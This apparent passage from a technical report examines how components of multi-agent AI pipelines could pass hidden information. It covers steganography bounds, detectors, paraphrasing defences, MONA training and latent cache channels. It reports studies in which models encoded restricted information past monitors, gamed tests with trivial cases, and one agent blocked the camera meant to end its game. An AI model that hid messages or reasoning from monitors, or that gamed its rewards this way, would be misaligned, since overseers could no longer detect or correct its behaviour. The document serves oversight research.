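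Simmons, the cryptographer who posed the problem, later summarised the main result in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. If each message includes bits that prove who sent it, the prisoners can use some of those bits to communicate secretly without changing the open part of the message. This makes forgery easier. For example, a forger has about one chance in a million of passing a 20-bit proof, but about one in 33,000 if the prisoners give up 5 of those bits. Under reasonable assumptions, detecting the hidden channel can be as hard as breaking the cipher behind the proof.

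In a factored pipeline, the components are the prisoners and the auditor is the warden, though the components need not intend to deceive. Two papers suggest that current models can already do some of this. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that agents with tools may be able to set up hidden communication. In *Who Else Is In?* (2026), agents recognised willing partners through clues in ordinary public discussion, often without monitors noticing.

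### How different the text has to be

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's job as a statistical test. Let $P_C$ be the distribution of ordinary messages and $P_S$ the distribution of messages with hidden content. The security of the hidden channel depends on the relative entropy, or divergence, between them:

$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x) \log_2 \frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}.$$

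The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as they become easier to tell apart.

Suppose that each ordinary message uses one of two interchangeable words, each half the time, and that hidden content shifts the split to 60/40. The divergence is then

$$0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.029 \text{ bits per message}.$$

For independent messages the divergences add up, so 200 messages give about 5.9 bits. The auditor's test reduces all 200 to a single verdict, and throwing away detail can't increase the divergence. If the test never flags ordinary text and misses a share $\beta$ of the cases with hidden content, the divergence between its verdicts on the two kinds of text is $\log_2(1/\beta)$. This can't exceed 5.9, so

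$$\beta \ge 2^{-5.9} \approx 0.017.$$

A detector with no false alarms must therefore miss at least 1.7% of cases.

The true figure is far worse than this bound. Any sequence of 200 word choices can occur in ordinary text, so a detector that never raises a false alarm can never raise an alarm. An auditor who accepts false alarms in 1% of cases could flag a set of 200 messages when the favoured word appears at least 117 times, but would still miss roughly 30% of the cases with hidden content.

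Checking after every message creates more chances for a false alarm. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* how a running test can control this. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and, after each message, multiplies it by the probability of that word choice with hidden content divided by its probability without. In the example, the favoured word multiplies the score by 1.2 and the other word by 0.8. In text without hidden content, the score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the auditor keeps checking, so the auditor can raise the alarm at 100. When hidden content produces a 60/40 split, the score takes roughly 230 messages on average to reach 100.

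Both tests assume that the auditor knows which word to count and how often it appears in ordinary text. If an innocent writer chooses the word 55% of the time, the false alarm rate of the 117-word test rises from 1% to about 18%.

When the distributions of messages with and without hidden content have zero divergence, no test of the text alone can detect the hidden content. Every possible message, or set of messages, is equally likely in both cases, so any rule flags both kinds equally often, even with a more capable monitor or a longer log.

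Such messages can still carry information because $P_S$ is an average over everything the sender might want to convey and over any key the sender and receiver share. Each message can depend on the secret while the average still matches ordinary text. Cachin showed that secure schemes exist if the ordinary text satisfies certain conditions.

Information hidden in a message can affect the pipeline's answer only if the receiving component uses that information. An auditor who finds nothing in the text may therefore be able to find signs of it in how the receiver responds to the message.

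### What a message is worth without the code

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues developed this idea in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (February 2026). They point out that Cachin's approach needs a known distribution of ordinary text, which nobody has for a language model's reasoning. Collecting examples of innocent reasoning would require knowing which examples are innocent. They instead compare how much a message helps its receiver with how much it helps a similarly capable observer who doesn't know the code.

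The auditor first chooses a task with a known right answer $Y$, some background material $X$, and a utility $u$ that scores responses. Let $Z$ be the message, and let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of ways a given agent could turn what it reads into a response. The best score that agent can expect without the message, and the best with it, are

$$U_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \sup_{d \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[u(Y, d(X))\big], \qquad U_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, Z) = \sup_{d \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[u(Y, d(X, Z))\big].$$

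The difference between them is the information in the message that the agent can use:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = U_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, Z) - U_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

This differs from information in the usual sense. A message in French contains plenty of information, but it is useless to an agent that can't read French.

The steganographic gap is the receiver's gain minus the observer's. Dividing by the receiver's gain gives a normalised version:

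$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{obs}}, \qquad \tilde{\Delta} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{obs}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}.$$

Suppose a trial has two vaguely described arms, and the task is to identify the placebo arm. Without the extractor's list, both the classifier and the observer guess, and are right 50% of the time. With the list, the classifier is right 90% of the time and the observer 70%. The classifier gains 40 percentage points and the observer gains 20, so the gap is 20 points. The normalised gap is 20/40, or 0.5, which means that half of the classifier's gain from the list is unavailable to the observer.

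Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on hidden content they had planted themselves, so they knew roughly what result to expect. The same model was both sender and receiver. It wrote out its reasoning and later answered from it. In the first experiment, the receiver read its reasoning in plain text, and the observer read a copy with some words in cipher. When the observer was an identical model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with all of them in cipher.

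In the second experiment, models learned to use code words while tracking a coin through a series of flips. One model learned a small codebook, another a larger one, and a third none. An observer with no codebook had a normalised gap of 0.92 against the model with the larger codebook and 0.70 against the model with the smaller one. An observer that knew the smaller codebook had a gap of only 0.29 when it read messages in the larger one. The observer lacked two code words in each of the last two comparisons, yet the gaps were very different. An auditor therefore has to measure how much an observer understands, because it can't be worked out from the number of code words the observer doesn't know.

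The third experiment was closer to a real audit because the auditing task differed from the one the model had been doing. A version of GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on reasoning in cipher, wrote programs with a backdoor that a secret input would activate. The auditor had to recover that input from the reasoning. The gap grew as training examples increased from 2,000 to 6,000.

### Choosing an observer and a task

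The gap is only meaningful if the observer is about as capable as the receiver. A positive gap shows that the receiver can use something the observer can't, but the reason may just be that the observer is weaker. A weak observer can also make the gap too small. In the first experiment, a 3-billion-parameter observer sometimes gained more from the plain parts of the reasoning than the 14-billion-parameter receiver did, because it was worse at answering the questions without them. This produced negative gaps when only a few words were in cipher.

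An unfamiliar style can also mislead an observer. In a separate experiment with summaries of loan applications, one gap was 52 points, and the observer was right only 48% of the time. The observer had learned from short summaries, but the summaries with hidden content were long. When Anwar and colleagues had the observer rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%, so about a third of the original gap had come from its trouble with the format.

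They suggest using several observers with different abilities. A gap that persists with very capable observers is stronger evidence that the message contains something hidden. Observers should also have time to think. On the coin task, the gap shrank as the observer got more time, and the observer worked out the code words more often.

For a factored pipeline, it's unclear whether the observer should be the same model as the components. Using the same model would match the components' abilities, but the observer may also share any convention they learned in training. In the third experiment, observers based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the receiver's family may be able to partly decode its cipher, although stricter guardrails in GPT-5 could also explain the difference. An auditor could use one observer that is the same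 model as the components and one that is different, and investigate when they disagree.

The choice of task matters just as much. Anwar and colleagues used reasoning with enciphered words but plain numbers for two tasks. The gap was close to zero for answering the original question, because the numbers were enough, but it rose sharply with the amount of cipher for detecting remarks about being in an evaluation. An auditor of the placebo pipeline who asks only about placebos could similarly miss a message about the authors' institution. Using several tasks helps, but nobody can list every possible task.

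A gap of zero doesn't show that a component's answer is independent of restricted information either. In another loan experiment, a model learned to write summaries that pointed to the right decision without mentioning the applicant's nationality, which determined that decision in the synthetic data. The trained model and an untrained observer both predicted the decision from the summaries with about 88% accuracy. The gap wasn't positive because any capable reader could get the information from the summaries. But nationality still affected the decision. The paired-run test, which changes only the restricted information, would be the right way to detect that effect.

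The method also requires an auditor who can replay the message, score the responses safely, and see the effect of the hidden content within the test. Most factored pipelines should meet the first two conditions. The third is harder to guarantee, and a receiver that has information about the test may not respond as it normally would.

### Watching agents from outside

An auditor often has less access than this. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) considers agents that belong to different organisations but share infrastructure. In one example, suppliers' agents bid on a procurement platform, and some of them secretly agree on who will win. The auditor sees messages, tool calls and timing, possibly for only some of the agents, but not the agents' weights, internal computations or private instructions.

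Ghanem's proposed detector combines five kinds of evidence:

- how strongly an agent's outputs depend on who ends up winning, over many runs
- whether it matters which agent did what, compared with randomly shuffled identities
- unusual frequencies of words and phrases
- the timing of messages and actions
- patterns in tool calls

The detector sets its alarm threshold using runs without collusion, so that false alarms occur in 1% or 0.1% of cases. The agents would then change their code in response to the detector for up to eight rounds. The main result would be how detection changes from round to round.

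This is a sensible test, because a detector that catches only a fixed code may be of little use. But Ghanem has not yet measured any detection rates. The paper labels all the rates it gives, including those that show a steep fall as the agents adapt, as illustrative placeholders.

Ghanem does prove a limit on what any detector of this kind can achieve. If a test has a false alarm rate $\alpha$, and $\varepsilon$ is the divergence between ordinary and collusive traces in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats), then

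$$\text{detection rate} \le \alpha + \sqrt{\varepsilon / 2}.$$

A test's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, and a standard inequality limits that difference to $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. For a single message in the 60/40 example, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.02, so the detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most about 10 percentage points. The limit is mainly useful for faint signals, because for 200 messages the formula allows a detection rate above 100%.

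The limit on detection is lower when the auditor sees only part of the traffic. If the messages are independent and the auditor sees a quarter of them, $\varepsilon$ falls to a quarter of its value and the detection rate's maximum advantage over the false alarm rate halves. But the trace includes tool calls as well as text, so the auditor might still detect agents whose messages look ordinary if their actions are too well coordinated.

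### Replaying a reworded message

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests a method for an auditor with more access. The auditor takes a message from the log, rewords it without changing its meaning, and replays both versions to the agent that received it. If the agent acts differently, it was probably responding to the wording. The auditor then repeats the test with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model in the same role that lacks the first agent's private instructions and notes.

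For an agent $L$, let $\pi_L(m)$ be the distribution of its actions after the original message $m$, and $\pi_L(m')$ the distribution after the reworded message. The measure is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi_B(m), \pi_B(m'))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi_O(m), \pi_O(m'))\big],$$

where $B$ is the intended partner, $O$ is the outsider, and TV is the total variation distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Suppose the partner lowers its price in 90% of replays with the original wording and otherwise keeps it the same, but lowers it in only 30% with the new wording. The distance is then 0.6. If the outsider lowers its price half the time either way, its distance is 0, and the measure is 0.6. Denamganaï also subtracts the differences that would occur by chance between two sets of replays of the same message.

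The test used simulated markets, each with three sellers and three buyers. In some markets, two sellers had a secret code carried by the wording of messages. Each kind of market ran ten times, and Denamganaï replayed 40 turns of each kind. For comparison, Claude Haiku 5.5 read the messages and judged whether there was collusion.

| Kind of market | Partner–outsider difference (95% interval) | Flagged from the speaker's messages | Flagged from all sellers' messages |
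|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, openly stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus and secret code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Secret code and stated intention | 0.48 when they agreed, 0.53 when they conflicted | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

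The replay test clearly separated the markets with a code from those without. The monitor failed to do so, and when it read every seller's messages, it flagged more markets with no collusion than markets with only the secret code. Sellers who weren't colluding often talked openly about minimum prices. The most informative comparison is between the second and fourth rows, where the speaker's messages came from the same script. The divergence between them was therefore zero, and no test of those messages could have told the markets apart, but the partner's behaviour still revealed the code.

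Denamganaï's test measures something slightly different from the steganographic gap. A message can contain information that the receiver could extract if asked but never acts on. The test detects only changes in the receiver's own decisions, which is closer to what a pipeline auditor needs to know. It also doesn't require a task with known answers.

This evidence is narrow. Denamganaï used one model in one environment and explicitly told the partner about the code. The sellers had no information about the test and didn't adapt to it. The test can't detect information hidden in a message's meaning, since rewording preserves the meaning. Because the outsider shares the partner's weights, it may respond to a convention that both acquired in training, which would shrink the difference. Denamganaï suggests adding an outsider from another provider, which seems particularly important for pipelines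 whose components all run on one model.

Auditors who have a model's weights can also examine its internal computations. Rose and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers of those computations, on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude. They then applied the probes to a card game in which players passed hidden signals. On each of four open-weight models, the best method ranked a colluding run above an honest one 99% to 100% of the time. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and examples of the probes' training data, identified only 11 of 20 colluding runs.

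These figures are impressive, but no single method was best on every task, so an auditor wouldn't know in advance which one to trust. The probes were less successful when collusion emerged without instructions. In one such environment, agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so better probes would be valuable there. Rose and colleagues also cite a later study with some evidence on how the probes perform when colluding agents know they are being monitored. The probes still ranked runs well, but the share they caught at a fixed threshold could drop sharply.

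### Rewriting every message

A developer can try to destroy hidden content, rather than detect it, by having another model rewrite each message before the next component reads it. Postal censors did this by hand during the Second World War. One changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?", suggesting that the original wording was a code.

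Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, tested rewriting against the strongest hidden-message schemes they could build. Denamganaï reports that rewriting limited those schemes to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. That is a large reduction, but a message of around 500 words, or three kilobytes, could still carry about nine bits, nearly enough to identify one institution among 1,000. The answer to the placebo question needs only one bit. The defence also requires a trusted rewriter that is too weak to read the hidden content, because a stronger one might preserve it.

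Anwar and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of rewriting on synthetic loan applications. An applicant's nationality determined the correct decision, and the financial facts alone gave the right decision only about 70% of the time. The researchers trained a model to hide the nationality in summaries, in one of six ways, and to make decisions from those summaries. Two ways used formatting, two used wording and two used content. A second model then rewrote 1,000 summaries of each kind, either lightly or heavily. The table shows how often the first model still made the right decision, with a separate figure for each of the two ways in a category.

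| Where the hidden information was | No rewriting | Light rewriting | Heavy rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100%, 100% | 100%, 96% | 61%, 74% |
| Wording | 100%, 100% | 84%, 50% | 38%, 52% |
| Content | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 95%, 100% |

Light rewriting fully removed the hidden information in only one of the six cases. Heavy rewriting worked much better on information hidden in formatting and wording, but had almost no effect on information hidden in content. A rewriter is meant to preserve the meaning of a message, so it also preserves any information hidden in that meaning. A step check may do better on content, because a checker with access to the application can assess whether the summary includes the right facts and describes them fairly.

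Heavy rewriting also damaged the summaries. A model that compared the originals with the rewritten versions flagged changed or lost relevant content in 16% of heavy rewrites and about 3% of light ones. One rewrite turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount. On summaries with nothing hidden in them, heavy rewriting lowered an observer's overall accuracy only from 69% to 66%, but accuracy on loans that should have been rejected fell from 67% to 59%, apparently because the rewriter had replaced precise figures with vaguer language.

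The four-step placebo pipeline has three handoffs between components. If heavy rewriting had an independent 16% chance of damaging each message, about 41% of runs would contain at least one damaged message, compared with about 9% for light rewriting. Many of those changes wouldn't affect the answer. But the rewriter is another component that makes mistakes, and someone has to check its output too.

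Rewriting can also be used to test for hidden content. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic has looked for encoded reasoning by training one copy of a model on original reasoning and another on a rewritten version, then comparing their performance. Either result is hard to interpret. If the two copies do equally well, there may have been no hidden content, or it may have survived the rewriting. If the copy trained on rewritten reasoning does worse, the rewriter may have removed a code or damaged the reasoning itself. Anwar and colleagues planted their hidden content deliberately, so their experiment shows that rewriting can fail, but not how often it would fail on codes that arise in ordinary training.

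They also trained a different kind of rewriter, a small model, on the coin-tracking task. They rewarded it for reducing the gap between the receiver and the observer, and penalised it when the receiver's answer changed. It nearly eliminated the gap, mostly by making the hidden content readable to the observer. This is better for an auditor than deleting the content, because it shows what the receiver was relying on. But the training depends on a chosen observer and task, so the rewriter may leave other hidden content untouched.

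## How training and non-text channels make messages unreadable

Anwar and colleagues planted codes in their models' messages on purpose. Codes can also develop when a developer trains a pipeline for good results. In some experimental pipelines, the components exchange messages that aren't text. Both possibilities weaken an early argument that agents built from language models would be easy to understand.

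### An argument for agents that keep their plans in text

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) made this argument in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. They define a language agent as a program that calls a language model repeatedly and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in files. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville. Each character's program records observations in a memory file, gives the important ones back to the model, and has the model write a plan for the next day. One character, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking people for their votes. Anyone who opens the files can read the goal and the plan. The network that wrote the plan is still opaque, but we explain people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires even though their neurons are opaque too.

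Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini relied heavily on being able to read an agent's plans. They started from an existing estimate of about 10% for the chance that human-level general AI leads to catastrophe through loss of control. In two example calculations for language agents, they lowered it to 1.9% and 0.05%. One reason was that even a less capable AI could spot a dangerous plan if the agent had to write it down.

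The argument assumes that the text contains everything one module passes to another, and that an outsider can work out what the text means to the modules. The words don't need to have their ordinary meaning. If a program stores the opposite of every task and reverses it before acting, an auditor can translate the stored text by reading the source code. But if a model learns an encoding in training, the rule for decoding it is somewhere in the model's weights, so reading the source code doesn't help.

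Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini gave two reasons to doubt that the underlying model would secretly pursue its own goals. They argued that the model has no information about its role in the agent, and that because its weights don't change during use, it would have to keep any long-term plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it. The first argument is weaker now because, according to Anderson, OpenAI trains models to work as subagents under an orchestrator. The second depends on people understanding what the model writes. A model also might not need to store a plan if it would form the same one again whenever it saw similar text.

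They were also not very worried about unfaithful reasoning, because the known examples involved biased prompts, which they didn't expect agents to receive. In a pipeline, however, much of the prompt comes from other components, and one of them may bias it by including its own guess.

A reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's forum version asked how much of an agent's real beliefs text can capture, since human planners also use beliefs they have never written down. If text leaves out a lot of useful information, developers have a reason to replace it with a format that carries more.

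### Rewarding a message for what happens later

Suppose a developer trains the extractor and the classifier in the placebo pipeline together, and rewards them only when the final answer is right. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever preceded a reward. If a certain order of trial arms helps the classifier, training reinforces that order, whether or not a person could see why. If famous hospitals run more placebo trials in the training data, training also reinforces any wording that reveals which hospital ran the trial.

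An obvious remedy is to add a step check to the reward, but this may not be enough. Let $r_1$ be the score for the first component's message and $r_2$ the reward for the final answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the first step to maximise

$$r_1 + \mathbb{E}[r_2].$$

Suppose a plain message leads to the right answer 70% of the time and a coded one always does. Each right answer earns one point. A monitor catches the code 10% of the time and deducts one point when it does. The coded message then earns 0.9 points on average and the plain one 0.7, so training favours the code.

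Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, proposed myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (*MONA*), which trains the first step on $r_1$ alone. Under MONA, the coded message in the example earns −0.1 and the plain one 0, so training favours the plain message even though the monitor misses nine codes out of ten. If the monitor missed every code, both messages would earn 0 and the first step would have no incentive to learn a code.

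The "non-myopic approval" in the name means that $r_1$ can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, but this judgement must not depend on what actually happens later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, as long as the overseer understands why the plan is useful.

### Loan decisions in two steps

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on synthetic loan applications. In the first step, the model read the full application and rewrote it without the applicant's nationality. A separate copy of the model, which did not change during training, monitored the rewrite and penalised any explicit or implicit reference to nationality. In the second step, the model saw only the rewrite and accepted or rejected the loan. As in Anwar and colleagues' loan data, nationality determined the right decision, and the finances alone indicated it only 70% of the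 time. A model that could pass on the nationality would therefore score much higher.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. The monitor detected almost nothing, giving an average penalty below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. Models trained with MONA received equally small penalties but scored only about as well as is possible without using nationality. Both methods used the same rewards and ran five times each.

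Farquhar and colleagues confirmed the difference with a version of the paired-run test. They changed the nationality on each application and kept everything else the same, including the answer scored as correct. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The ordinary model had learned to present the same facts slightly differently depending on nationality, and to use those variations when deciding. Farquhar and colleagues believe this was the first demonstration of steganography arising from a standard reinforcement learning setup for language-model agents.

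In one experiment, they accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model received a higher reward for mentioning nationality. It still encoded the nationality instead of stating it. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. If rewarding the outcome can produce a code by itself, removing monitors from training may not be enough to keep messages readable.

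A second task shows that an intermediate message can be useless even when nothing in it is encoded. The model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the first step depended on whether each test was valid and correct, but not on whether the tests covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, and then programs that didn't solve the problem. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate, thorough set. An auditor who checked the trivial tests one at a time would have approved them all, because each one was correct.

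### The cost of training one step at a time

A model trained with MONA will almost always earn less reward than one trained in the ordinary way. That is fine in the loan task, because the lost reward came from using nationality. In general, though, MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and which a model trained with MONA would probably not have found. For this reason, they did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, and preferred better monitoring while the risks were limited.

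How well training one step at a time works also depends on how accurate the overseer's approval is. In a simple grid world, an agent had to push a box into a hole, and one-step training worked well when approval was accurate. With noisier approval, the agent had to optimise over more steps to do the task at all, but when it optimised over too many, it learned to block the camera that was supposed to end the game.

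MONA can fail if the approval depends on outcomes. Another version of the loan experiment gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the score of the resulting decision as the approval. The first step soon learned to convey nationality in a way that influenced the fixed copy. Step checkers that learn from final answers may be fine for auditing, but this result limits their use in training. If a checker has learned to predict success, training a component on its scores could reward any message that leads to the right answer, even an unreadable one.

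The method also does not prevent bad behaviour within a single step, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected test outputs. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately. Many current subagents would exceed that limit, since they may take hundreds of actions before reporting back. If a developer treats all those actions as one step and rewards the report, the subagent can still learn to use private notes or codes while it works.

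### Shorter messages under a token budget

Anderson expects a related pressure from the way companies train subagents. When agents have to finish a task within a limited number of tokens or turns, training rewards efficient messages, which may be harder to interpret and monitor. This prediction is plausible, but Anderson offers no measurements to support it. The Hermes experiment is weak evidence against it, because the subagents' messages stayed readable after training on final answers.

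Short messages can still be auditable. If an extractor writes "2 arms: azi, pbo" to save tokens, an auditor can learn the abbreviations in a minute. It is more worrying if the agents come to understand a message differently from everyone else. A developer could check for this by saving the model at intervals during training and measuring the steganographic gap each time, with the model from before joint training as the observer. A growing gap would be a warning sign even if every message still looked like English.

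### Sending internal state instead of words

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. *Beyond tokens* (2026) calls the output of each layer a hidden state. The model uses the last hidden state to choose the next token, and most of the information in it never reaches the text. The model also keeps a key-value cache, which holds numbers from every layer for each token it has already processed.

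Components can send each other these numbers directly. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), one agent passes its final hidden states to another through a small trained adapter. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) converts one model's cache into a form another model can use. The main attraction is speed, because writing and rereading text is slow. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) report in *Latent Cache Flow* that their early version was 8.5 times faster than text for agents with different contexts. Deployed agents still communicate in text, according to *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026).

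Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe one of the simplest methods, LatentMAS, in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*. It needs no training, but all the agents have to run on the same model. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence:

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions.
2. Instead of choosing a word, it feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, after multiplying it by a fixed matrix that makes it resemble an ordinary embedding. It typically repeats this 40 to 80 times.
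3. The program copies the planner's cache from every layer and places it in front of the critic's cache. The critic can then use the planner's material as if it had processed that material itself.
4. The critic and the refiner do the same in turn.
5. The solver receives the accumulated cache and writes the answer in words.

The table compares LatentMAS with the same four agents communicating in text, using the model Qwen3-8B.

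| Task | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, LatentMAS | Output tokens, text | Output tokens, LatentMAS | Seconds per run, text | Seconds per run, LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 92.3% | 93.8% | 2,324 | 860 | 1,739 | 543 |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 75.0% | 75.3% | 4,260 | 1,555 | 1,923 | 928 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 69.5% | 74.6% | 3,695 | 1,164 | 3,628 | 1,275 |
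| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 53.3% | 56.7% | 38,596 | 8,953 | 2,808 | 688 |

The speed gains are large and the accuracy gains mostly small. The gap on AIME 2024 is one problem out of 30. Across nine benchmarks, Zou and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 2.8% over text when agents work in sequence, at about four times the speed. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* cites a later controlled study in which messages of this kind matched text but never beat it. Speed and cost may still be reason enough to adopt them.

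Zou and colleagues also estimate how much text would be needed to replace one of these wordless steps. They assume that each of a hidden state's $d$ dimensions can express one independent feature as positive, negative or absent. With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, representing every possible state requires at least

$$\frac{d \log 3}{\log |V|}$$

tokens of text. This is about 236 tokens for the smaller Qwen3-4B, so 40 steps could hold as much as 9,400 tokens. The model probably uses only a small part of that capacity, but an auditor can't tell which part.

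### What is left for an auditor to read

In LatentMAS, an auditor can read the question, each agent's instructions and the final answer, but everything else is numbers. The copied cache covers the sender's whole input as well as its conclusions. In the placebo pipeline, the classifier would receive the extractor's processed version of the entire paper, including the authors' institution, instead of just a list of arms, so the two steps would no longer be isolated. *LCGuard* (2026) makes a similar point about private data, which may stay recoverable from a cache several agents later. Safety checks on text and tool calls don't limit what the cache contains.

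Zou and colleagues offer a partial solution, a "debug mode" in which each agent also writes a text response from the same context, but the next agent still receives only the cache. They checked the text by hand for 100 grade-school maths problems. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and contained an error in 18 of the 20 where the final answer was wrong.

An auditor who used this text as an alarm would therefore have caught 18 of 20 wrong answers with three false alarms, which is quite useful. But the text and the cache come from the same model working on the same problem, so both may go wrong because the problem is hard. In one example, a single sentence of the problem sets a doll's price equal to that of three action figures and then gives the price of a red car. The refiner's text wrongly added the price of a car to the doll's price, and the solver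 made the same mistake. The refiner may have passed the mistake on, or the solver, which could also see the problem, may have misread the same confusing sentence. The next component never receives the debug text that a step check would evaluate.

*Draft-KV* (2026) instead trains cache messages so that text can be reconstructed from them. This is an improvement because the text comes from the actual message, but the message could also contain information that isn't in the text.

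A cache also makes it harder to use an independent checker. A checker built on another company's model can read an English message, but it needs a trained converter to read a cache from the pipeline's model, and the auditor then has to trust the converter.

### Swapping one cache for another

Auditors can test whether a message matters without being able to read it. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) did this for LatentMAS in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* They gave the sender four made-up facts, each pairing two random strings, and asked the receiver a four-option question that only those facts could answer. With the sender's cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache containing irrelevant facts, it got 23% to 25% right, about the same as guessing. With the cache from a different question, it chose the answer that fitted the wrong cache about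 64% of the time. So the channel can carry private facts almost perfectly, and the receiver often acts on them even when they are misleading.

On ordinary benchmarks, by contrast, giving the receiver the cache from another problem changed accuracy for the Qwen3 models by less than the 2.8-point average gain that Zou and colleagues had reported. On MedQA, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with the cache from another question lowered accuracy by only 0.4. The receiver there seems to need a normal-looking cache, but not the content specific to the question.

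In a smaller study, *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) found more mixed results. On 60 competition maths problems, the messages raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points. Messages from a different problem raised it by 8.3 points, and using messages from the same problem added the other 6.7 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 12.5).

A performance gain is therefore poor evidence about what a channel carries. *Cache-to-Cache* reports consistently better results than text, yet Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of the private facts through its released converter. A more serious mistake for an audit would be to conclude that a channel is harmless because swapping caches has no effect on a benchmark. The same channel could pass on a secret perfectly if the receiver needed it. Even when swapping caches has an effect, it shows only that the content matters, not what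 it is.

### Redwood's proposal for disclosure

A company may not tell an outside auditor which kind of channel its agents use. In September 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research asked AI companies to make this public (*Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability*, 2026). Monitorability here means how easily someone can monitor a model's written reasoning or its communication with other models.

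The first request is for regular, externally verified reports on how much reasoning and communication a company's models could do without text. Redwood suggests measuring opaque serial depth, an idea from Google DeepMind. This is roughly the longest chain of computation a model can do without producing something readable. If we count only layers, an ordinary 36-layer model has a depth of about 36, because it has to choose a word after each pass. If it feeds its hidden state back 40 times, as in LatentMAS, the depth rises to about 1,500.

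This number would not reflect some of the sharing that matters most in a pipeline. If one agent reads a document and passes its cache to another, the depth hardly increases, but the second agent receives everything in the document. Redwood acknowledges this problem and also asks companies to disclose whether their agents communicate through internal states, store shared memories as internal states, or receive parts of each other's caches.

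The second request is that companies publish what they know about how architecture and training affect monitorability, and that outside experts review the unredacted results and run their own experiments, perhaps every six months. The third is that companies publish a policy on how they trade off performance against monitorability. The reports would cover all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Including prototypes seems sensible, because a company can abandon an unreadable design more easily before it has built products on it.

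Redwood accepts that companies would have to reveal some intellectual property, but tries to limit how much. The outside verifiers wouldn't necessarily see the architecture. They could interview employees, who could also report false claims to them. Limiting disclosure makes the proposal easier to accept, but it also makes the reports depend heavily on what employees know and are willing to say.

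Redwood's sketch of the tests is less developed for pipelines than for single models, and it leaves out communication between agents. In its main example, a model tries to complete a harmful side task while a monitor reads its reasoning and actions, and the testers prompt or train the model to avoid detection. Cheng and colleagues' made-up facts could help test part of what the sketch omits. Testers could give one agent a made-up fact that the design is supposed to keep from another, then measure how often the second agent's answers depend on it.

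## When agreement between components counts as evidence

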